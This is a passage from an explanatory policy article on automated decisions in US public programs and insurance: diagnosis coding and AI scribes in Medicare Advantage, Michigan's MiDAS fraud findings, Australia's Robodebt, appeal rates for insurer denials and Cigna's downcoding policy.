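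CMS once planned to correct for this with a fee-for-service adjuster, but decided against one in the 2023 rule. The reasoning behind an adjuster is sound as long as a plan makes no more errors than doctors in traditional Medicare do. It would excuse a group like The Villages Health only if about half of the conditions recorded in traditional Medicare were also unsupported.

### What accurate codes can cost

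Audits count only codes that the records fail to support. MedPAC estimates that all the extra coding in private plans, whether or not the codes are valid, will cost $22 billion in 2026. That is part of the $76 billion, or 14%, more that MedPAC projects Medicare will spend on members of private plans than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. Another $57 billion arises because private plans tend to attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict. Other factors reduce the total by about $3 billion.

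The coding gap is shrinking. Before CMS's 5.9% cut is applied, risk scores were an estimated 14% too high in 2024, and MedPAC projects that they will be 10% too high in 2026. MedPAC credits a new payment formula, which CMS phased in over those years to reduce the effect of differences in coding. But the projections should be treated with caution, because MedPAC lowered its 2025 estimate from 16.4% to 12.5% after it received newer data, according to Georgetown CHIR's *The Game(ing) isn't Over*. In a memo for the insurers' side, Buck cites a report that a change in MedPAC's method had nearly quadrupled an earlier estimate of overpayments, although the program had not changed.

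Coding intensity also varies widely around the average. In 2024, about 16% of members were in plans that did not code intensively enough to offset CMS's cut, which left those plans worse off. Eight organisations coded more than 20% above traditional Medicare's level.

Insurers reply that fuller coding can simply be more accurate. MedPAC accepts this as one cause of the gap and lists fraud as another, but says the available data often make it impossible to separate the causes. But a plan can be overpaid even if all its codes are correct.

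Suppose that 1,000 out of 10,000 people in traditional Medicare have an illness that costs $3,000 a year to treat, but doctors record it for only 700. The $900,000 spent on the other 300 raises the average cost of people without the code, and so raises the base payment for everyone. If a private plan has the same 10,000 people and records all 1,000 cases, Medicare pays for the extra 300 twice, once in the base payment and once through their codes. The plan receives about $870,000 more than its members' care costs.

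Insurers use the same reasoning to defend the adjuster. If auditors should allow for wrong codes in traditional Medicare, then CMS should also allow for missing ones. USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* uses "upcoding" broadly, to mean recording more diagnoses than is normal in traditional Medicare, which a plan can do without submitting any false codes.

The dispute is therefore over the size of the gap. If the 1.5% to 2% that Buck cites is comparable with MedPAC's 10%, the 5.9% cut is already too large and leaves scores about 4% too low (1.02 × 0.941 = 0.96).

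Changes in dementia diagnoses suggest that coding responds to money. CMS removed dementia from the list of diagnoses that affect payment in 2014 and restored it in 2020. KFF Health News reported that a Senate report published in January 2026 cites researchers who found that the rate of new dementia diagnoses in private plans then rose by 11.5% relative to traditional Medicare. The payment change probably didn't make dementia itself more common in private plans, but doctors may have diagnosed people they would previously have missed, so the increase doesn't show how many of the new diagnoses were wrong.

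### Software that writes the note

At Kaiser, software allegedly suggested diagnoses after the doctor had written her note. Newer AI note-takers listen to the visit and draft the note themselves, and coding software proposes diagnoses from the text. Both tools could make a patient appear sicker, either by recording an illness that the doctor discussed but would have forgotten to write down, or by turning a passing remark into a diagnosis. In traditional Medicare, a more detailed note can also justify billing for a more complex visit.

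The enforcement cases show how such suggestions can go wrong, although they often came from people rather than software. In August 2026, a company that manages primary care practices agreed to pay $14.1 million to settle one such case, according to Sidley's *$14.1 Million FCA Settlement Underscores Medicare Advantage Coding Scrutiny* (2026). The government alleged that the company's coders entered diagnoses such as depression and drug dependence as suggestions in patients' electronic records before their visits, then followed up with leading questions if the doctor did not add them. Software that made the same suggestions would put similar pressure on doctors at a much lower cost per patient.

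The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims predicts that the government will look more closely at AI tools that suggest diagnoses or fill them in automatically, though Kaiser's alleged conduct ended in 2018, before the current generation of language models. The firm also cites the Senate report of January 2026, which described UnitedHealth's extensive use of data and AI to search for diagnoses. The investigators reviewed more than 50,000 pages of company documents, and UnitedHealth disputed their findings. None of these sources measures how much a tool changes what doctors bill.

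Even a small effect would be expensive. By MedPAC's figures, each additional 1% on private plans' risk scores costs Medicare about $6 billion a year. Some of that increase might be temporary, because doctors in traditional Medicare can use the same tools. If they also recorded more diagnoses, the gap with private plans would narrow and CMS would eventually pay less for each diagnosis.

To measure the effect, researchers could compare diagnoses per visit before and after adoption at clinics that adopted a tool at different times. They would also need to separate real diagnoses from false ones. Suppose a tool adds 110 diagnoses per 1,000 visits, of which 100 are real and 10 are false. More than 90% of the additions are correct, so a clinic might reasonably regard the tool as an improvement. Over 10 million visits, it would also produce 100,000 false diagnoses. At Kaiser's average of $2,000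 each, they would cost $200 million, apart from any effect on the patients' later care.

Ordinary audits might miss most of these errors. An auditor checks whether the note supports the code, but if software wrote the note, both may contain the same mistake. Employees at The Villages Health created a similar problem by hand when they added sentences about treatment along with the diagnosis. The consultant there had to look for repeated, template-like language. A language model can word every note differently, so the auditor would need a recording of the visit, or an examination of the patient, to check the diagnosis.

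## Michigan's automated fraud findings against unemployed workers

Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed nearly all the fraud findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015, and reversed 70% of them. The rate isn't an estimate from a few hundred records, as it is in audits of Medicare Advantage plans. Nobody had appealed the findings the agency reviewed, so the rate also doesn't depend on which workers were willing to appeal.

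The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, started all of these cases and decided most of them. A disputed week of benefits might be worth $362, but a finding of fraud could add a penalty of four times the disputed amount.

### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

Five former claimants sued over MiDAS in federal court, and Judge David Lawson described the process in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling. He called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed logic trees, which are fixed chains of if-then rules. The agency wrote the rules, and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, programmed them. A typical case went like this:

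1. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with what the worker had reported, and flagged any mismatch. Staff could also open a case, for instance after an employer complained that the worker had quit.
2. MiDAS issued a multiple-choice questionnaire. The worker had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper.
3. If she didn't answer in time, the logic trees produced a finding that she had intentionally misled the agency. Certain answers had the same result, even if she indicated that she had not meant to give false information.
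4. MiDAS sent notices of the finding and a bill. She had 30 days to appeal.
5. If she neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS arranged to seize her tax refunds. If those did not cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages.

MiDAS could not judge whether someone had intended to deceive the agency, even though intent distinguishes fraud from a mistake. An employee could carry out any stage except generating the questionnaire. When the software carried out a stage, the file showed "batch" instead of an employee's name.

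### Averaging a quarter's wages

Employers reported wages by the quarter, but Michigan paid benefits by the week. To compare the two, the agency sometimes divided the quarter's wages evenly among its weeks, a practice known as income averaging or income spreading.

Suppose a worker earns $1,300 a week for the first seven weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims $362 a week in unemployment benefits for the remaining six.

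| | Each of weeks 1–7 | Each of weeks 8–13 | Whole quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages she earned | $1,300 | $0 | $9,100 |
| Wages after averaging | $700 | $700 | $9,100 |
| Benefits she received | $0 | $362 | $2,172 |

The wage total is right, but all 13 weekly figures are wrong. The worker truthfully reported no wages for the last six weeks, but the figures make it look as if she hid $700 a week, or $4,200. If $700 a week is too much to qualify for any benefit, the agency asks her to repay the $2,172 she received. With a penalty of four times that amount, she owes $10,860 in total.

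Averaging pay over a quarter is accurate only for people with steady earnings. Anyone who loses a job in the middle of a quarter has both wages and unemployed weeks in that quarter, so the method works worst for the people who claim unemployment benefits. Its errors are also correlated, because the same rule gives the wrong result for every honest worker with a similar pattern of employment.

CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, had recommended averaging when the employer did not respond and the worker gave no credible information about her earnings. A worker could therefore be harmed by her employer's failure to respond as well as her own. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) says that the US Department of Labor later disallowed averaging, and that employers often failed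 to supply weekly figures even during the review.

One of the five plaintiffs, Khadija Cole, received a notice stating that she had earned $733.45 in each of 13 weeks and that the agency had overpaid her by $362 in each. Lawson took the identical weekly amounts as evidence that averaging had triggered the agency's case against her. Cole later admitted fraud in an agreement with the agency during her bankruptcy, so her example doesn't show that the accusation was false.

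### Silence as an admission

A worker could have explained the gap in her earnings if she had seen the questionnaire. But MiDAS searched up to six years of past claims and often posted the questionnaire to an online account the person had used only while collecting benefits. According to the complaint summarised in *Cahoo v. Sas Inst. Inc* (E.D. Mich. 2018), some of these accounts were dormant and some people never received a questionnaire.

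The agency's new form made matters worse. CSG had advised the agency to explain the suspected overpayment and make clear that a reply was required. The form did neither, and it did not warn people that they would be found to have committed fraud if they did not reply.

When someone didn't answer a question, MiDAS filled in that they intended to commit fraud. This is much harder to justify than Omnicare's software filling in 99 refills when nobody entered a number, because silence is weak evidence of guilt. Suppose 1,000 people receive the questionnaire and 100 of them committed fraud. Suppose also that 95 of the guilty don't answer, and neither do 720 of the 900 honest people, because most no longer use their accounts. Then about 12% of those who don't answer are guilty, compared with 10% of the whole group.

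Some claimants may have seen more from the agency than they remembered. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2022), Judge Lawson of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that someone had checked Patti Jo Cahoo's account 22 times between the first questionnaire and the fraud findings. Cahoo admitted that she deleted some of the agency's emails and left letters unread because she was no longer seeking benefits. Ignoring those messages was careless, but it isn't evidence that she lied about her claim.

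### Why the agency automated

MiDAS replaced a 30-year-old mainframe. Its goals included better customer service, more accurate data, stronger security and lower operating costs, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). The state unemployment agency wanted the software to decide as many parts of the claims process as possible, according to a summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). A state report quoted in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) said the system was designed to run efficiently and without human intervention.

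The agency also wanted to catch more fraud. CSG had urged it to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty was too harsh. In hindsight, that reluctance looks like a useful safeguard, and the software had no equivalent. CSG proposed that MiDAS suggest decisions for an examiner to review, rather than full automation, though an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. Kaiser's doctors allegedly faced a similar obstacle when they refused a suggested diagnosis.

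Fraud and overpayment are real problems for unemployment agencies. Bridge Michigan reports that a later audit found more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or living in nursing homes. Comparing wage records with claims is a reasonable way to decide which cases to investigate. Michigan's mistake was to issue fraud findings in flagged cases without investigating them.

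The findings also brought in money. The fund that receives penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and legislators had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. A false accusation could therefore improve the state's finances until someone overturned it, though this doesn't show that anyone designed MiDAS to raise revenue.

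### Rechecking the findings

The agency stopped automated fraud findings in August 2015. In December 2016 it announced that it had reviewed 22,427 cases and overturned 93% (FOX 17, *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions*, 2016). Michigan Building Trades (2017) reports that 20,965 were overturned. After pressure from Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, the agency extended the review to cases in which its staff had played some part.

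The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the results of its review in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). For each case, reviewers asked whether the agency had overpaid the worker and, if so, whether the worker had tried to commit fraud.

| Group of findings | Reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated, first batch (December 2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
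| Fully automated, complete review (August 2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement, partial results (May 2017) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Referred to an investigator, complete review (August 2017) | 22,589 | 44% |
| All findings, complete review (August 2017) | 62,784 | 70% |

People usually quote a 93% reversal rate, but the state's final figure for automated findings is 85%. The state's announcements give no reason for the increase in such findings from about 22,000 to about 40,000. If the larger group includes the first batch, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest. *Automated Stategraft*, a case study by law professor Kohl, applies the 93% rate to all 60,000-plus findings, which overstates the overall rate. SBAM, a Michigan business association, puts total reversals at 43,928.

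The review left out 4,955 cases that workers had already taken through an appeal, but including them would make little difference. The overall error rate would be 65% if all of those findings were right and 72% if all were wrong. Michigan's Auditor General had already reported that judges affirmed 8% of the fraud findings that reached them, but that figure covers only people who appealed.

A worker could still owe money after a reversal. According to the agency, most of the reversed cases involved people who had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The fraud findings were still wrong, because fraud requires intent and the penalty was for fraud. But the injustice was smaller for a worker who should have repaid $2,000 than for one who owed nothing.

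The agency also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Some of those workers may really have hidden earnings that the agency could no longer prove. But the agency was reviewing its own decisions, and an outside reviewer might have reversed more of them.

### What human review changed

Findings that involved an investigator were about half as likely to be wrong as automated ones. The investigators' work may not explain the whole difference, because the agency did not assign cases at random. If investigators received more cases in which the worker had answered the questionnaire, for example, they would have had better information than the software did.

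The 44% figure may also understate how much investigators helped, because it counts only the cases in which the agency found fraud. Suppose MiDAS flags 1,000 people, of whom 150 committed fraud. If the software finds them all guilty, 85% of its findings are wrong. If investigators instead review the same cases, catch all 150 guilty people and clear 730 of the 850 innocent ones, they wrongly accuse the other 120. Then 44% of their 270 findings are wrong, but they prevent 86% of the false accusations. The state's figures do not include how many people investigators cleared.

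Other evidence suggests that staff often repeated the software's mistakes. Lawson found that employees could apply the software's logic trees, which required a finding of fraud if the worker didn't reply. When the agency had reviewed about half of the cases with staff involvement, it reported that averaged wages caused 72% of the reversals. Employees could have discovered that error by asking for weekly pay records. Those who accepted the averaged figures added little more to the decision than the Cigna doctors who signed denials in batches.

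"Staff involvement" could also mean very little. A state witness said that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, another of the five plaintiffs. But her file marked each change of stage "batch", and the changes came seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Employees did handle almost every stage of Michelle Davison's case. After one of the agency's letters came back undelivered, she phoned in a new address, but nobody sent her the questionnaire again. She eventually won a late appeal.

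### From a finding to a seized tax refund

The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes the case of Grant Bauserman, who collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014 after leaving a manufacturing company. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had been ineligible, accused him of misleading it, and billed him $19,910. He protested online before the deadline. The state's hearing office sent the matter back to the agency, which still took his tax refund in June 2015. On 30 September, three weeks after he filed a lawsuit, the agency accepted that he had been eligible and declared its findings "null and void". It later returned his money.

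Teddy Broe, who joined that lawsuit, missed the deadline because the agency had sent its messages to an online account he no longer used. The agency billed him more than $8,000 and seized his tax refunds before reversing the finding and repaying him.

For most people, the penalty was the largest part of the bill. It was twice the overpayment if the overpayment was under $500, and four times the overpayment otherwise. Cahoo's bill was $7,095 in benefits plus a $28,380 penalty. Michigan has since cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100% of the overpayment, according to Kohl.

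The agency billed Mendyk $32,748, of which $9,355 was for benefits. Between 2014 and 2016 it collected $5,983.71 from her wages and tax refunds. She conceded she had reported her wages incorrectly, but said it was a mistake. She filed for bankruptcy in December 2016, and in a later agreement with the agency she admitted fraud and promised to pay $6,793.70.

Three of the five plaintiffs in that case filed for bankruptcy, and Kohl writes that many other claimants did too. Lawson did not decide whether the agency's bills caused the bankruptcies, and people who have lost their jobs often have other debts. A fraud finding could also make it harder to clear debts through bankruptcy. In January 2017 the agency asked the bankruptcy court not to cancel Cahoo's debt because of her alleged fraud. About a month later it reconsidered the finding, after a settlement in another case.

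### Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency

That other case, *Zynda v. Arwood*, was a federal suit over the agency's future conduct, while Bauserman's suit sought money for what had already happened. In the 2017 *Zynda* settlement, the state agreed to suspend collection on the automated findings and review them.

He sued in Michigan's Court of Claims on behalf of everyone in a similar position, arguing that the agency had taken people's property without due process, meaning proper notice and a chance to be heard. In 2017 an appeals court held that he had sued too late, because it counted the deadline from the date of the notices. The state Supreme Court reversed in 2019, holding that the harm occurred when the agency took the money.

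The case later returned to the Supreme Court over whether people could claim damages. The agency argued they already had other remedies, such as the appeals process. In July 2022, by four votes to three, the court held that people can sue the state for damages over a violation of the Michigan Constitution unless the constitution assigns enforcement to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already exists. Two of the dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have kept an earlier test, which she thought ruled out damages in this case. The majority had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and the parties settled before a trial could test them.

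The court approved the $20 million settlement on 29 January 2024. About 3,200 people shared it, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer, Michael Pitt, told Bridge Michigan that all of them would receive more than they had lost, with substantial extra payments for those who had suffered a traumatic event.

By the agency's count, the state had wrongly accused about 40,000 people, so those 3,200 were a small part of the group. According to Michigan Public (2023), the settlement covered only people who had been forced to pay, or had lost tax refunds, without a chance to defend themselves. Many others had never paid anything. In the first batch of reviews, the agency reversed nearly 21,000 findings, but only 2,571 people were due refunds, which totalled $5.4 million, or about $2,100 each.

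The state refunded more than $20.8 million as a result of the whole review. Including the settlement, it paid about $41 million, or roughly $930 for each reversed finding. That may well have covered the money it wrongly collected, but probably not all the other harm. If 1% of the reversed findings had contributed to a bankruptcy or eviction that cost the worker $50,000, those losses alone would have been about $22 million.

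The federal plaintiffs had less success against the people who ran the system. Lawson refused to let them represent a wider class, and the Sixth Circuit ruled for two agency supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023). By then the case concerned only four people, and the court held that the procedures used against them had not violated clearly established law.

### Robodebt

Australia made the same averaging error on a larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, took people's yearly income from tax records and divided it evenly among the fortnights of the year, or of the reported period of employment. Wages could then appear in fortnights when someone had been out of work and on welfare, and the government demanded repayment from hundreds of thousands of people. Someone is more likely to start or lose a job over a year than over a quarter. A Royal Commission,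 a formal public inquiry, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025). It also found that Robodebt had pushed vulnerable people further into debt and caused multiple suicides, according to The Sun Malaysia. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. The settlement brings the government's total spending on repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion.

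## Who appeals, and who has no way to contest a decision

Michigan could count its wrongful fraud findings because the agency reopened cases that nobody had appealed. Health insurers seldom reopen unappealed denials. Most of what the public knows about their mistakes comes from the small share of denials that patients and doctors appeal.

### The latest appeal figures

Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 53 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million of them at least in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. About 380,000 appeals therefore succeeded, while nobody appealed 3.6 million of the denials.

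A federal rule required more types of insurers to publish such rates for 2025, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected them from the largest companies. Medicaid is the public program for people with low incomes, and marketplace plans are policies people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov.

| Type of plan, 2025 | Non-urgent requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
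|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The newer success rate for Medicare Advantage appeals, 67%, leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and KFF weighted each company's rate by its membership, not by its number of appeals. The fall from 81% therefore doesn't show that appeals became harder to win. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so a company that reports a 0% success rate may have rejected every appeal or received none. No public figures exist for the self-funded plans that cover most workers with insurance from a private employer.

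Patients appeal much less often when they have already had the treatment and the dispute is over the bill. Marketplace insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2024, and patients appealed at least 262,982, or 0.3%, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Insurers upheld about two-thirds of the appealed denials, and patients then took at least 5,881 cases to an outside reviewer. Only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for in-network denials were about medical necessity, while 25% were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or a missing detail. So many of the 85 million denials were probably correct, or at least easy to fix without an appeal.

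### What an overturn rate leaves unknown

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000,000 denials, patients appeal 0.2% of them, and 90% of the appeals succeed. That is 2,000 appeals and 1,800 reversals. The appeals don't show how many of the other 998,000 denials were wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if none of them were, to 99.98%, if all of them were.

Let a be the appeal rate, w the overturn rate, and q the share of unappealed denials that are wrong. If every appeal reaches the right result, then

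error rate = a × w + (1 − a) × q.

Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, the error rate lies between a × w and 1 − a × (1 − w). This range is 1 − a wide, so its width depends only on the share of people who appeal. If patients in the example had won 10% of their appeals instead of 90%, the range would have been 0.02% to 99.82%, which is just as wide.

| Denials | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
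|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| Marketplace in-network claims, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing home admission | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Medicare Advantage, rehabilitation hospital | 31% | 43% | 13.3% | 82.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term acute care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13.0% | 77.0% |

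Even the lower limits are uncertain, because a reversal doesn't always mean the denial was a mistake. The doctor may have left out a document and supplied it on appeal, in which case the insurer could have been right both times. Medicare Advantage insurers also have a reason to reverse denials, because if they uphold one, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers may prefer reversing a denial to taking that risk, especially if they expect few people to appeal.

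The nursing home figures fit that explanation well. They come from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which looked at 19 insurers' decisions in June 2024. naviHealth, the UnitedHealth company that owns nH Predict, handled half of the requests for nursing home admission and denied 14% of them. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

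An insurer that reverses 997 of 1,000 denials on appeal is probably not weighing each case afresh. Perhaps nearly all the denials were clear mistakes, or perhaps the company concedes as a matter of policy. Either way, an appeal almost guaranteed admission, and patients who didn't appeal went without it or paid for it themselves. Insurance groups called the Inspector General's findings skewed, outdated and incomplete, according to Healthcare Dive. UnitedHealth has said that naviHealth's coordinators stopped using nH Predict in prior authorization in 2023, so the 2024 denials are not evidence about that program.

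The overturn rate was far lower for more expensive care. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that insurers denied more than half of the hospital requests in the table above and that most of the appeals failed. The error rate could still easily be higher for the hospitals than for nursing homes, so overturn rates alone don't show where insurers make their worst decisions.

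Independent reviewers have no reason to concede, so their decisions are better evidence about the cases they see. In New York, they overturned 46.7% of 51,394 denials between 2019 and 2025, according to *Many denied health insurance claims are overturned*, a news summary of a research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The rate rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025, Healthcare Dive reports. The study did not investigate why. Insurers may have been making worse decisions, or patients may have become better at choosing and arguing their cases. The study also covers only people persistent enough to appeal outside the insurer.

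### Checking a random sample of denials

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), by the HHS Inspector General's office, used a better approach. The office drew a random sample of denials by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers from the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them. After the office dropped ineligible cases, 247 prior authorization denials and 183 payment denials remained, according to a legal commentary co-written by Pandya.

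Thirteen percent of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have paid for the care. Some insurers applied their own stricter criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others asked for more documents when the file already contained enough. The Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* reports a projected 1,631 wrongful denials out of nearly 12,300 that week, or nearly 85,000 a year at the same pace.

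The 13% error rate is far below the overturn rate of around 80% mostly because of who appeals. In 2019 people appealed 7.5% of prior authorization denials in Medicare Advantage and won more than eight in ten of those appeals. If every reversal corrected an error, reversals would account for about 6 of the 13 percentage points. The other 7 would come from the 92.5% of denials that nobody appealed, about one in 13 of which would have been wrong. More than half of the wrongful denials would therefore have gone unchallenged, even though patients and doctors would have chosen well which denials to appeal.

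The office found that 18% of denied payment requests met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's own billing rules. Most of these errors came from staff who overlooked something, such as a document, or from software that the insurer had not programmed or updated correctly. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 56.2 million payment requests in 2018 and reversed 258,524 of those denials on appeal. If 18% of the denials were wrong, there were about 10 million errors, or 39 for each reversal. The true ratio may be lower, because doctors in an insurer's network usually contest payments through a process in their contract, and the count of reversals may not include those disputes.

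The sample is small and more than seven years old. If it had been a simple random sample, the 13% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. Since 2024, Medicare has required private plans to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria, which should remove one cause of the errors if insurers comply.

The 2022 study appears to have no direct successor for Medicare Advantage. HHS OIG has since sampled denials by Medicaid plans, but it tested whether the plans had followed federal and state requirements. It found that 21 of 100 denials by Health Share of Oregon broke at least one requirement. HHS OIG's *Louisiana Healthcare Connections Generally Complied With Federal and State Process Requirements* (2026) found violations in 12 of 76 denials of mental health and addiction services. A plan can break these rules by sending a correct denial too late, so these denials were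 not all wrongful. HHS OIG chose both plans because they had the most denials in their states, so they may not be typical.

### Why so few people appeal

Many people have no reason to appeal, because the denial was right or because the doctor's office fixed a code and sent the claim again. But appeals also take time and effort that a small bill often doesn't justify. Nick van Terheyden needed seven months and three rounds to make Cigna pay for a $350 blood test. With an even chance of winning, an appeal over $350 is worth $175 on average, so for someone who values her time at $25 an hour, it isn't worthwhile if it takes more than seven hours.

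Appeal rates in Medicare Advantage rise with the cost of the care denied. A stay in a long-term acute care hospital costs traditional Medicare $43,000 on average, and people appeal 36% of those denials. The figures are $24,000 and 31% for rehabilitation hospitals, and $16,000 and 18% for nursing homes. The sickest patients don't have the lowest appeal rate, but they may not be filing the appeals themselves. A relative or doctor can file for them, and the facility has its own financial reason to help. An elderly patient without a relative or doctor to file is in a much weaker position.

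An initial denial delayed these kinds of care by five to six days on average, according to KFF, and many members pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital. A patient who doesn't know how long an appeal will take may think it better to go home.

Other people don't know they can appeal, or never learn that there is anything to contest. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent expert, and 51% were unsure. Among people with marketplace plans, 34% knew of the right. In Michigan, the unemployment agency often sent questions to online accounts that people no longer used.

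Patients may also be unable to tell from a denial letter what went wrong. A patient who thinks a doctor studied her records and found the test unnecessary may accept the decision. If she knew that software had failed to find her diagnosis code on a list, she could ask her doctor's office to check the code. A Virginia bill would make insurers tell patients when they had used artificial intelligence in a denial, but in February 2026 a House committee postponed it until 2027, according to PRIA, which tracks legislation. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approve or deny with the help of such technology.

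AI may also make appeals easier, since a language model can draft a letter from the denial and the medical record in minutes. More appeals would make wrongful denials more expensive for insurers.

### Downcoding

Doctors have the same problem with small losses when an insurer cuts their bills. In the United States, doctors bill an office visit under a code that reflects its complexity, and insurers pay more for more complex visits. An insurer "downcodes" a bill when it replaces the doctor's code with a lower one and pays the lower price.

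On 1 October 2025 Cigna introduced a policy, R49, that lets it lower the billed level of a higher-level visit by one. The policy applies to doctors who, in Cigna's view, consistently bill higher levels than the main diagnosis and other details on the claim call for (Cantrell, 2025, *Cigna’s downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups*). Cigna does not read the medical record first, and a doctor who disagrees has to send it in and appeal. Doctors can leave the program if a later review supports their coding, according to the Indiana State Medical Association's *Cigna launches new reimbursement policy*.

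Cigna's concern is legitimate, because some doctors bill for more complex visits than they provide. But a doctor may also bill at high levels because she treats complicated patients, and a diagnosis code says little about how complicated a visit was. Cigna can identify doctors whose billing is unusual, but it needs the record of the visit to tell whether a particular bill is incorrect.

Suppose each cut costs the doctor $40, an appeal takes $25 of staff time, and 60% of the cuts are wrong. An appeal then brings in $24 on average and costs $25, so she never appeals. If Cigna cuts 500 of her visits in a year, she loses $12,000 that she had earned. She would probably appeal if she could settle all 500 by submitting a random sample of 50 records, which would cost her $1,250. The insurer might take the absence of appeals as agreement.

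Regulators in California and Maryland intervened. Cigna paused the policy in California after the state's medical association questioned its legality. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Consent Order* (2026) found that Cigna had reduced codes based only on its own assessment and had delayed money it owed to doctors. Cigna accepted the order without a hearing, paid an $80,000 penalty and had to stop the automatic cuts. At $40 a visit, an insurer would save that much on 2,000 visits. The order doesn't include the number of bills Cigna had cut or how many of the cuts were wrong.

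Insurers in Maryland can challenge a high code, but they have to do some work before they can pay less. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Bulletin 26-9* told all insurers that they may not change a code on their own assessment, pay the lower price and leave the doctor to object. An insurer can dispute a claim and ask for more information. If an audit has shown a pattern of improper coding by a doctor, the insurer can require that doctor to attach medical records to each claim.

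Cigna said the policy affected about 1% of the doctors in its national network, according to The Baltimore Sun's *Maryland orders Cigna to halt underpaying doctors or give cause*. Maryland looked at four other large insurers and did not find them downcoding, though it had issued an order against Aetna for the practice in 2021. AASM, a society of sleep doctors, lists more than ten other insurers nationally with active or proposed downcoding programs, including UnitedHealthcare, Humana and Anthem. It says many of them rely on claims data instead of clinical review.

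A Virginia act approved on 13 April 2026 regulates downcoding but does not ban it, so either a person or an electronic system may reduce a code (Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 881* (2026)). The system must follow correct coding standards and consider all the relevant patient data on the claim (Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026)). The insurer must tell the doctor about each reduction and allow at least 180 days to dispute it, and a person must decide the dispute.

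These rules do more to notify doctors of cuts than to make the cuts easier to dispute. The system need only consider what is on the claim, so an insurer may still be able to cut codes without opening a medical record. The act lets doctors dispute cuts in batches, but only "for each individual patient". That helps with a patient who comes every month, but a doctor with one cut for each of 500 patients would still have to file 500 disputes.

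More states may follow. A New York bill would treat downcoding as an adverse decision about a patient's care, according to the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons' *Downcoding Action Guide* (2026). The guide also describes an older program in which Virginia's Medicaid agency automatically cut payments for emergency visits if the diagnosis was one of 790 "avoidable" ones. The agency stopped after a federal judge ruled against the program in 2023, but doctors later lost a suit to recover payments going back to 2020.

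### What a patient can recover under ERISA

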